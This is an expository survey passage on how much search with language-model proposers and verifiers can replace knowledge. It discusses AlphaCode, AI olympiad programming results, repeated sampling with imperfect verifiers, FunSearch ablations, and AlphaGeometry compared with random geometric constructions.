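*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) described AlphaCode's programs as mixtures of human ones. It compared 44 correct AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human submissions to the same problems. More than 90% of the fragments in AlphaCode's code also appeared in the human code. The human program closest to each AlphaCode program had an average similarity of 0.56 for C++ and 0.50 for Python, where 1 means identical. Four of AlphaCode's programs matched a human one exactly, all on problems with a difficulty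 score of 800, one of the lowest in the study.

This is weak evidence of copying. The fragments were only three tokens long, and almost any ordinary program is made up of common fragments of that length. The problems also came out after AlphaCode's training data ended, so it can't have copied those particular submissions. Correct solutions to an easy problem tend to look alike. Still, neither study rules out that AlphaCode was recombining familiar techniques. Human contestants do that too, and the term "world knowledge" here includes it.

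### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor based on Gemini Pro, a stronger and more general language model. With up to a million samples per problem, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems from a set of recent contests, compared with 25% for the original. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million, a 10,000-fold reduction, or about 13 bits.

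The comparison does not isolate a single change, because Google DeepMind also used more and better contest data, sampled from several versions of the model, and trained a second model to choose the most promising program from each group. But better selection probably explains little of the gain at 100 samples. About 5% of AlphaCode 2's programs passed the worked examples, so 100 samples would leave five on average, and the system could often submit them all because it was allowed ten submissions. The pass rate varies widely between problems, but most of the improvement must have come from generating better programs.

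Even with better proposals, the solve rate kept rising with the logarithm of the sampling budget. Human help with checking also improved results. When programmers gave the system extra conditions for its filter, it rose from about the 85th percentile of contestants to above the 90th. Google DeepMind considered the system too costly to run at scale and noted that it depended heavily on filtering out obviously bad programs.

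### Contests in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now compete with the best human contestants. Developers who have published how many candidates their systems use usually report hundreds or thousands. Much of the evidence comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for individual programmers with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can make 50 submissions per problem and get partial credit for solving restricted versions, called subtasks.

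OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. For each subtask of the 2024 contest, o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions and chose among them with an elaborate hand-designed procedure. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and needed 10,000 submissions to get just above the gold-medal threshold. The later o3 passed the threshold with 50 submissions, about 1,000 samples per problem and a much simpler selection method. OpenAI observed that o3's reasoning partly reproduced the hand-designed procedure, so some knowledge had moved from the human setup into the proposer. However, OpenAI ran o3 after the contest and with more recent training data, which makes its result a little less convincing.

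At the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals in September 2025, university teams had 12 problems to solve. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran tests and revised their work in light of all the attempts, but Lin and Cheng don't give the number of candidate solutions. OpenAI's models solved all 12, according to Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*.

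Small models can reach this level too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an open model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. The model scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI problems, just above the gold threshold, with up to 50 rounds of 40 candidates for each subtask, and 507.66 with up to 5,000 candidates.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published IOI result. NVIDIA's system attempted the 2026 problems during the contest, before their public release, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports. The run kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The system could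 use up to 760 GPUs.

For each problem, the system generated four rounds of 200 candidates and a final round of 1,000. It submitted ten programs per round and included their scores in the next round's prompts. The larger final round may not have mattered much. In five later runs with 200 candidates in every round, the system averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8.

Training was again hard to replace with more samples. Before its specialised training, NVIDIA's smaller model scored 272 points on the 2025 problems, counting its best result on each subtask from 200 samples. After the training, it averaged 291 with one sample. Much of what it learned came from another model, which had written 1.2 million worked solutions. As with AlphaCode, the better model also gained more from extra samples. NVIDIA's larger model was about 13 points ahead of the smaller one with one sample and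 44 points ahead with 200.

AlphaCode and NVIDIA's larger model may have generated similar numbers of tokens per problem, although AlphaCode drew a million samples and NVIDIA's model 1,800. AlphaCode's samples were capped at 768 tokens, and most were probably a few hundred tokens long. At around 200 tokens each, a million samples would come to about 200 million tokens. On the 2025 problems, NVIDIA's model wrote about 84,000 tokens per sample, nearly all of them presumably reasoning. If its samples were as long in the 2026 contest, it produced about 150 million tokens per problem.

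So the total amount of text per problem may hardly have changed. A reasoning model can try an approach, find a flaw and start again within one sample, so the number of samples no longer measures how much it searches. Unless the model can run code as it works, this inner search has no external verifier, and the model has to recognise bad ideas itself, which requires knowing a good deal about algorithms.

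## Can repeated sampling make a weak model match a strong one?

With AlphaCode, extra samples were an inefficient substitute for training. A weak model could still catch up with a strong one, because weak models are often much cheaper to run and a strong model may get only one attempt. In 2024, two groups of researchers studied such comparisons and reached nearly opposite conclusions. They differed mainly in how far they trusted the verifier.

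### The case for sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 independent samples per problem on four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain math word problems, and a sample counts as correct if its final answer is right. MiniF2F-MATH requires formal proofs, which a program called Lean checks. CodeContests contains programming problems that AlphaCode's designers collected.

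With 100 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of 128 MATH problems. With 10,000 samples, this share, called coverage, rose to 98.44%, or all but two problems. With enough samples, the Llama models' coverage exceeded the first-attempt score of GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, on every benchmark.

The researchers also tried SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same tools, solved 26.7% for $51. However, an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's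 own tests, and a developer with a new bug would not usually have such tests.

Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar slopes when plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage. AlphaCode's larger models, by contrast, had steeper curves. A weaker model can still be better for the same amount of computation, even though it needs more samples. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters always covered more of GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH than the one with 70 billion when both used equal computation, but on CodeContests the larger model was almost always better.

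### Where sampling finds nothing

Brown and colleagues also tested the Pythia family, eight older open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote 1.4 million programs for CodeContests, 10,000 for each of 140 problems, and none were correct.

Size alone doesn't explain this. Gemma-2B, a Google model about a sixth as large as the biggest Pythia, solved 0.02% of the problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on less code. That would fit the AlphaCode ablations, although Gemma and Pythia differ in other ways too.

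The Pythia models did surprisingly well on MATH. The 160-million-parameter model solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. The higher score probably reflects lucky guesses more than an ability to solve the problems. MATH checks only the final answer, which is often a short number, so a model that has learned what answers usually look like will sometimes guess the right one. Guessing a correct program is harder, because it must give the right output for many hidden inputs.

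Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 correct-answer solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found valid steps in over 90% of them. But these are grade-school problems, and this model is far stronger than the small Pythia. One of the problems had a wrong answer in the answer key. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave that wrong answer at least three times, so the problem counted as solved in its coverage score. It counted as a failure for the larger Llama model, which never gave that answer in 10,000 samples.

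### When the tests accept wrong programs

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives a less hopeful result for a system that draws samples until one passes the tests and then returns it. If the tests accept some wrong programs (false positives), the system will sometimes return one. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct, because each new sample has the same chance of being correct and the same chance of being a false positive.

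They illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's performance on a set of short Python tasks. The tasks are either easy (58%) or hard (42%), and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This gives the following numbers per 1,000 samples.

| Tasks | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
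|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 870 | 130 | 33 | 96% |
| Hard | 130 | 870 | 218 | 37% |

Ten times as many samples would give ten times as many programs of every kind, so the last column would stay the same. With unlimited samples, the system returns a program for every task, and about 72% of those programs are correct. That is better than the 56% the model gets with one sample, but no number of samples would let it match a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

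Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct and f the chance that a wrong sample passes, and suppose that every correct sample passes. Then the chance that any one sample passes is s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance of returning a correct answer after N samples is

(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

Only the part in square brackets depends on the budget, and it can't exceed 1, so p/s is the ceiling. With small budgets the ceiling hardly matters. Iyengar proves that the loss compared with a perfect verifier is at most N × f. For example, if the verifier passes one wrong sample in 100,000, drawing 1,000 samples loses at most one percentage point.

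Extra samples can do harm. A large budget is spent mostly on hard tasks, because easy tasks get a passing program early, and on hard tasks most of the programs that pass are wrong. In the example above, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best budget is two samples per task, and an unlimited budget is worse than a single sample. Stroebl and colleagues tested four real models and assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best budget for each model was five samples or fewer. If a wrong program does less harm, the best budget for some models can be much larger.

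### Weaker models and false positives

The ceiling matters more because it varies from model to model. Stroebl and colleagues measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks for which other researchers later wrote much more thorough tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to check whether a program was really correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A false positive for this task also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

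The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of samples would have let them match it. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite pattern. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. The two findings are compatible because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. If, for illustration, Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time on every task and GPT-4o 85%, then 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be correct, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's.

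An unsound verifier therefore doesn't give every proposer the same guarantee. How much a pass is worth depends partly on what the proposer knows.

The ceiling disappears when the verifier is sound. A proof checker such as Lean rejects every invalid proof, so f is zero. Rejecting some correct answers does little harm, since the system can draw more samples. With Lean as the verifier, Llama-3-8B-Instruct overtook GPT-4o's first-attempt score.

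Better tests also raise the ceiling, and Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. They left open what would happen if a language model wrote the tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) suggests that adding more model-written tests may not be enough. It kept the number of candidate programs at 64 and increased the number of tests, but when the tests shared a false premise about the task, the system made nearly as many wrong choices as before.

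### Choosing without a verifier

Many problems have no test or proof checker, and the simplest way to choose among samples is then to pick the most common answer. Brown and colleagues tried this and two methods that use a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose by more than 15 points, but the most that any of the three selection methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

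Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting stops improving because, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, and the model outputs 12 in 40% of its samples and 15 in 30%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 samples will almost always return 12. Coverage, the chance that at least one of those samples is right, is practically 100%.

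One test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on 500 MATH problems. With 256 samples per problem, at least one answer was correct on 88% of them. Taking a vote and choosing the most common answer was less accurate, levelling off at 45% after about 64 samples. Voting still helped because the model's wrong answers tended to differ from one another. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but on many others the correct answer was still the most common one.

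A better selector needs information that sampling can't provide, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove with a simple case. A proposer chooses uniformly among 100 possible answers, exactly one of which is wrong, so it is right 99% of the time. But the distribution of its samples is the same whichever answer is wrong, so drawing more samples doesn't help identify the wrong one. The selector has to learn about the answers in some other way, such as by running a test or knowing the subject.

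Their more encouraging theorem shows that even a little information can go a long way. Suppose a judge compares a good candidate with a bad one and prefers the good one with probability ½ + σ. If the system draws k candidates and takes r independent votes on each pair, the chance of choosing badly is at most

(chance that no candidate is good) + k² × e^(−2rσ²).

For eight candidates and a judge that is right 60% of the time, about 440 votes per pair bring the second term below 1%.

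In practice, judges' mistakes are often not independent. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that, for a third of them, at least six of eight language-model judges marked the answer correct. Taking nine judgements of each answer instead of one changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the extra judgements added between 1.2 and 4.8 points.

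Another option is to combine different kinds of judges, as a system called Weaver does. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which describes Weaver, reports that it can help smaller models match larger ones. Its benefits vary a lot, though. In Iyengar's analysis, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for ordinary judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than asking a single judge once.

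Giving the judge more context also helps. In a software-repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, candidates from a Qwen model included a correct repair for 79.2% of the problems. From the same candidates, the judge picked a correct repair for 67.0% of the problems when it saw limited context and 69.6% when it had access to the full code repository.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

The gap between generating a right answer and selecting it can be especially wide for difficult mathematics. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry solutions and tested it on 441 hard problems. A single sample was right 24.2% of the time, and 16 samples included a right answer for 68.9% of the problems. A vote among those samples, weighted by a trained judge, picked the right answer for only 38.0%. Going from 8 to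 16 samples raised coverage by 8.6 points but the accuracy of the vote by only 0.1.

When at least three of the 16 samples had the right answer, the vote chose it 75.6% of the time, compared with 4.9% when only one sample had it. This especially limits weak models, because the extra problems they cover by drawing many samples are mostly ones on which right answers are rare.

Yue and Qu also used GPT-5.4 to check the reasoning behind one correct answer to each of 195 problems, without indicating which answers were correct. It accepted 12 of the derivations as supported by the premises, rejected 181 and left two undecided. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, eight of which were rejections. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict in some cases, since about 12% of its rejections concerned facts that the written description of the figure left open. Still, many of the model's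 right answers seem to have come from faulty arguments. If the model had to produce a proof that a checker would accept, its coverage would probably be far below 68.9%.

### Newer models

GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solves 67.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt. That is a higher share than DeepSeek's model solved in 2024 with 250 attempts per problem, although the two models were tested on different selections of SWE-bench problems.

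Sampling can still lift a small model to the level of a larger one. In the study by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, the coverage of the small model GPT-5.4 nano levelled off at about 79%. When judges that never saw the hidden tests chose among eight of its attempts, the system solved 76.4% of the problems, equal to the published score of Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, a more capable Anthropic model. A version with fewer judgements solved 76.2% at $1.10 per problem, close to the published $1.05 for Claude, though the two systems ran under different conditions.

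In this case, sampling and selection closed a gap of about nine points for a model that could already solve two-thirds of the problems by itself. Selection was no longer the main obstacle, because for 89% of the problems the system still missed, none of the eight candidates was a correct repair.

The way developers train newer models may partly explain why coverage levelled off. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), training a model to reason often improves its first attempt but reduces its coverage over many attempts. The model more often follows lines of reasoning like those in its training examples, so it tries unusual ones less often. *HypoSpace* (2025) similarly found that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, leading models kept proposing the same few valid ones. Finding all the others by sampling could take an astronomical number of attempts.

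More samples still help on some difficult tasks. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested models on problems about formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points with each doubling of the samples and showed no sign of leveling off, but it remained too low to be useful on the hardest problems.

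Mixing several weak models has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, Iyengar calculated that mixing would add 5 points if the models failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6. Stronger systems also share failures. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined. Iyengar counted only one result per system for each problem, so further attempts might solve some of the 26. Others may have faulty tests.

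## How far can selection carry a proposer that knows little?

Repeated sampling discards failed candidates. An *evolutionary search* keeps the highest-scoring candidates, even if they fail, and has the proposer vary or combine them, so each round starts from the best work so far. If scores can rise in small steps, as with the lock whose dials click one at a time, even a proposer that knows little might make a lot of progress.

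Google DeepMind's FunSearch is a good test of that idea because its designers tried replacing the language model with random edits. Other researchers later made a similar comparison in olympiad geometry, where random guesses did much better.

### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's best-known problem is a bigger version of a puzzle based on the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection with no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians write each card as a vector, a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, and call a collection with no set a *cap set*. They know the largest possible size for up to six features. With eight features there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set previously found had 496. *Mathematical discoveries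 from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch found one with 512.

When FunSearch looks for large cap sets, its language model writes only a short function that gives each vector a priority. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, a fixed *skeleton* that goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a set with two already chosen. The first version of the function returns zero for every vector. Each new version's score is the size of the cap set it produces.

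To get a new function, the system picks two earlier ones, favouring high scores and short code. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then adds the first line of version 2, described as an improvement on version 1. Codey, a Google code-writing model with no special training on these problems, writes the rest.

The system keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, so that one mediocre idea can't spread to all of them. Every four hours, it clears the five worst islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the other five.

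On the eight-feature problem, only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of the record size, 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their results took around a million samples. If each run sampled that many programs, there was one success for about every 35 million programs.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, had already used language models to vary programs in this way. They argued that a model trained on code, including records of changes to it, can approximate the changes a person would be likely to make, whereas genetic programming, an older method of evolving programs, relies on random edits. Their system produced hundreds of thousands of working programs that design simulated walking robots. The model had never seen this task in pre-training, so at the start it contributed knowledge of code rather than of robots.

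### Removing one part at a time

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on a related problem involving *admissible sets*, which are collections of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s that serve as recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. In the set they call I(15,10), each vector has 15 entries, ten of which are not zero, and no two vectors have their zeros in the same places. The zeros can be placed in 3,003 ways, so a full-size set has 3,003 vectors. The problem is hard because any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or where two entries are 0 and the third is not.

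The skeleton for this problem already used a discovery from an earlier run. FunSearch had found a full-size set for vectors with 12 entries, using a program that handled the entries in four groups of three. The researchers read the program, checked the set, and found that it stays the same when the entries in any group rotate. They then wrote a skeleton that builds only sets with this kind of symmetry. With that skeleton, the priority function for I(15,10) ranks 2,432 building blocks instead of about 3.1 million individual vectors. So people had shrunk the list more than a thousandfold before the ablations began, using an idea that came partly from the search.

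The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports five runs of each version, with these results:

| Version | Runs that found all 3,003 vectors |
|---|---|
| Full system with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
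| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

A version that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail all five runs about 8% of the time, so these counts can't reliably rank the versions. The average set sizes are more informative, and by that measure evolution and the skeleton mattered most among the parts around the model.

The version without evolution is ordinary repeated sampling from the original prompt. The version without the skeleton still added vectors one by one in order of priority, but the model had to write code that sorted the whole list instead of code that scored a single vector.

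An independent test also found that sampling alone was not enough. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on the (15,10) admissible set and three other problems. With 10,000 samples and no evolution, eight of the models fell between 4.2% and 4.6% short of the best known results, on average. The eight ranged from a coding model with 6.7 billion parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the larger ones were not reliably better. UniXcoder, an older model with 0.3 billion parameters, fell 9.2% short.

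Even 100,000 samples from GPT-3.5 left a large gap. A very simple evolutionary loop keeps only the best program so far, shows it to the model and asks for another. On average, this loop did better with 500 samples than GPT-3.5 alone did with 5,000.

These models are now old. A basic ability to write code made a large difference, but beyond that, a stronger model added little when it had to start from scratch each time. When Zhang and colleagues added an evolutionary loop, the choice of model made a clear difference on three of the four problems.

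### Random edits in place of a language model

The random version of FunSearch makes small changes to the priority function. At each step, it inserts a new variable at a random place, sets it to the result of a random operation such as a product, a logarithm or a median, and deletes or alters some of the existing operations. After more than 50 million programs, about 25 times as many as the full system needed, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003.

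This can be read as a success for selection, since a proposer that had learned nothing came within 8% of a perfect result. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the random runs exceeded their expectations, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

However, the 8% figure overstates what the random edits achieved, because the skeleton alone accounts for much of the result. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis reports figures from FunSearch's best run, which the team gave him. The starting function, which treats every vector alike, already produces a set that is 61% of the maximum size, or 1,161 vectors short. Random edits eventually closed about four-fifths of that gap.

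The language model was also much faster than random edits. In its best run, the system was 468 vectors short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls and finished after 1,732,100. According to Davis, random edits needed more than a million programs to get within 800 vectors. At that stage, random editing took over a thousand times as many edits as the language model, which gives the model an advantage of at least ten bits.

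The random editor also had some knowledge built into it. The researchers tuned it by hand so that it could in principle reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found, and they kept finding operations they had left out. The operations they list are all arithmetic or array functions. But one program that produced a full I(15,10) consists largely of if-statements that compare each entry with its neighbours, which the random editor can't write directly with those operations. It may have plateaued partly because its set of operations was too limited. But choosing a good set also takes knowledge, and a model trained on code already has one.

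A complete search with no proposer did worse still on the larger problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried to find admissible sets with a SAT solver, a program that systematically searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They ran 1,024 copies for at least 50 hours each on five problems of increasing size, and the solver solved only the smallest. It solved three when given extra constraints that an earlier researcher had worked out by hand. FunSearch solved four without the symmetry and all five with it.

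The comparison on the largest problem, I(15,10), is uneven because the solver had the older constraints while FunSearch had the symmetry. The solver might also have done better with only 2,432 building blocks to choose from. FunSearch had the further advantage of searching for a short program that generates the set, while the solver had to decide which vectors to include. People chose what FunSearch would search for when they set it up.

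### Did the model know what it was working on?

Davis argues that FunSearch's success is no evidence of how much mathematics the language model knows. In his account, the model is never told what the problem is or what the rest of the program does. It repeatedly receives two functions and writes a third. Even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place, he suggests, would have no chance to use its ability, because nobody would have told it that it was working on cap sets.

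That isn't quite right. The example prompt that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print begins with the line "Finds large cap sets" and describes the function as returning the priority for adding an element to the cap set. A brilliant mathematician could work out a lot from that, including that elements were probably being added in order of priority. The prompt does leave out the skeleton and the scoring function, as Davis says.

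None of the ablations removed these clues, so we can't tell whether Codey used them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model "does not use much context about the problem" and see it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. So they and Davis mostly agree about the model's use of mathematics. But a proposer that knows little mathematics can still know a lot that helps, such as what a scoring function usually looks like and how programmers revise one. That counts as world knowledge in the sense used here, and the random edits show how much slower the search was without it.

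Some evidence also points to a useful bias towards regularity. Three of five runs found a full-size set with 12 entries per vector before the researchers had built in any symmetry. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards concise programs and to the model's tendency to write code like a person's. Davis finds a bias towards short code plausible but says there is little evidence for it. Any such bias may not come from the model, because the system itself favours shorter programs when it builds a prompt.

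Davis also considered FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, though Google DeepMind later developed the approach into AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaGeometry

Olympiad geometry problems usually require a proof of some fact about a figure, such as that three points lie on a line. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe AlphaGeometry, which splits the work between a small language model and a symbolic engine. The engine starts from the facts given in the problem and applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or can derive no new facts.

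The engine can't add anything to the figure, but many proofs need an extra point. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. In AlphaGeometry, the language model proposes such points one at a time, and the engine tries the proof again after each. The only feedback from the engine is whether it completed the proof.

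The model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and it learned geometry from computer-generated proofs, none of them written by people. Trinh and colleagues generated random figures, let the engine derive whatever it could, and looked for conclusions whose proofs relied on points that the conclusion didn't mention. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed such points. The model's knowledge thus came from an enormous search done before it saw any test problem.

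On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the model's help. The system still solved 21 when the researchers trained the model on only 20% of the data. The search normally keeps the 512 most promising sequences of added points and extends them up to 16 times. Keeping only eight sequences also gave 21 solutions. So did extending them at most twice, which means that most of the solvable problems needed no more than two added points.

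General knowledge was much less useful than this narrow training. When GPT-4 suggested the points, the system solved 15 problems, one more than the engine alone. With human-written rules for adding points instead, it solved 18. Trinh and colleagues also tested Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into algebra and needs no proposer. In theory it can solve all 30 problems, but it solved only ten when given 48 hours for each.

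### Random points

Almost two years later, Duan, Liang and colleagues found in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) that choosing the points at random works about as well as AlphaGeometry on these problems. Their system, HAGeo, has no language model. When its engine can't find a proof, HAGeo adds as many as six points and tries again, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

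Its better version looks for coincidences. The program has coordinates for everything in the figure, so it can calculate, for example, that the midpoint between two points falls on an existing circle. Points like this are more likely to be useful, and HAGeo picks at random among them, along with some ordinary random points. This puts knowledge into the generator, much as DENDRAL's planning rules did, but only in the form of a few simple rules.

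| Engine | Source of the extra points | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Fixed human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Trained language model | 25 |
| HAGeo's | None | 15 |
| HAGeo's | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo's | Coincidences in the figure | 28 |

Duan and colleagues put AlphaGeometry's score at 24 because they found that one of its proofs assumes, without justification, that three points lie on a line.

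Surprisingly, random points beat the human-written rules by seven problems. Duan and colleagues point out that the rules were rigid templates, which suggest a particular point only when the figure contains a particular pattern. Random choice can also produce points that no template would suggest. AlphaCode's random topic tags had a similar advantage.

The engines also differed. HAGeo's took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's. HAGeo's can also recognise that two differently defined points are the same. Each attempt had a time limit, so a faster engine could finish more proofs. Running AlphaGeometry's language model with the faster engine would isolate the value of the model, but the published comparison doesn't include that combination. *GenesisGeo* (2025) gives some indirect evidence from a newer system whose language model has 0.6 billion parameters, about four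 times as many as AlphaGeometry's. The system solved 24 of the 30 problems with one model and 26 with two, so it wasn't a clear improvement on random points either.

The 30 problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. They ran AlphaGeometry on the same machine as HAGeo, so it could keep only 16 sequences of points instead of 512. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the number of attempts per problem in brackets.

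| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random (2,048) | Random (8,192) | Coincidences (2,048) | Coincidences (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

On the easiest problems, random points did nearly as well as HAGeo's rules, but from level 4 up, random points solved less than half as many problems with 2,048 attempts. Quadrupling the random attempts solved 14 more problems across the whole collection, while switching to the rules solved 59 more with no extra attempts. So even in geometry, a little knowledge helped much more than quadrupling the search, especially on harder problems.

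### Why random guesses worked better in geometry

A rough count shows why random points can work. In a figure with 12 points, there are 66 midpoints, 132 ways to reflect one point in another, 660 perpendiculars from a point to a line through two others, and 1,485 intersections of lines through separate pairs. That makes about 2,300 candidates, ignoring circles and duplicates. If a proof needs one particular point, six random choices will include it about once in 390 attempts, so 4,096 attempts will almost certainly include it. If a proof needs two particular points, the chance per attempt falls to about one in 183,000, and if it needs three, to about one in 100 million.

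Random choice should therefore do well on problems that need one extra point, or that have many suitable pairs, and fail quite suddenly beyond those. The results fit this fairly well. AlphaGeometry's ablation suggests that most of the 30 problems it solved need no more than two points, and the success rate of random choice fell quickly as the problems got harder.

The engine makes this possible by supplying nearly all of a proof's steps without any guessing. The longest proof that Trinh and colleagues generated had 247 steps, of which only two added points. The proposer has to make one or two good choices, and useless points do little harm beyond slowing the engine down.

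In FunSearch, the skeleton uses a priority function to build a valid set, but it can't make up for a mediocre function, so the proposer has to get many details of the code right together. Graded scores help until no small change improves them, and the random editor's plateau suggests that it got stuck this way. Escaping may take a larger rewrite, and a random editor would be very unlikely to produce a useful one. A model that knows how people write code can replace the whole function and still produce something that works.

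Success also depends on how common good solutions are, which varied greatly between FunSearch's problems. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set. But with the same model and the same kind of loop, all ten runs beat the two standard methods on a problem about packing items, as they arrive, into as few boxes as possible.

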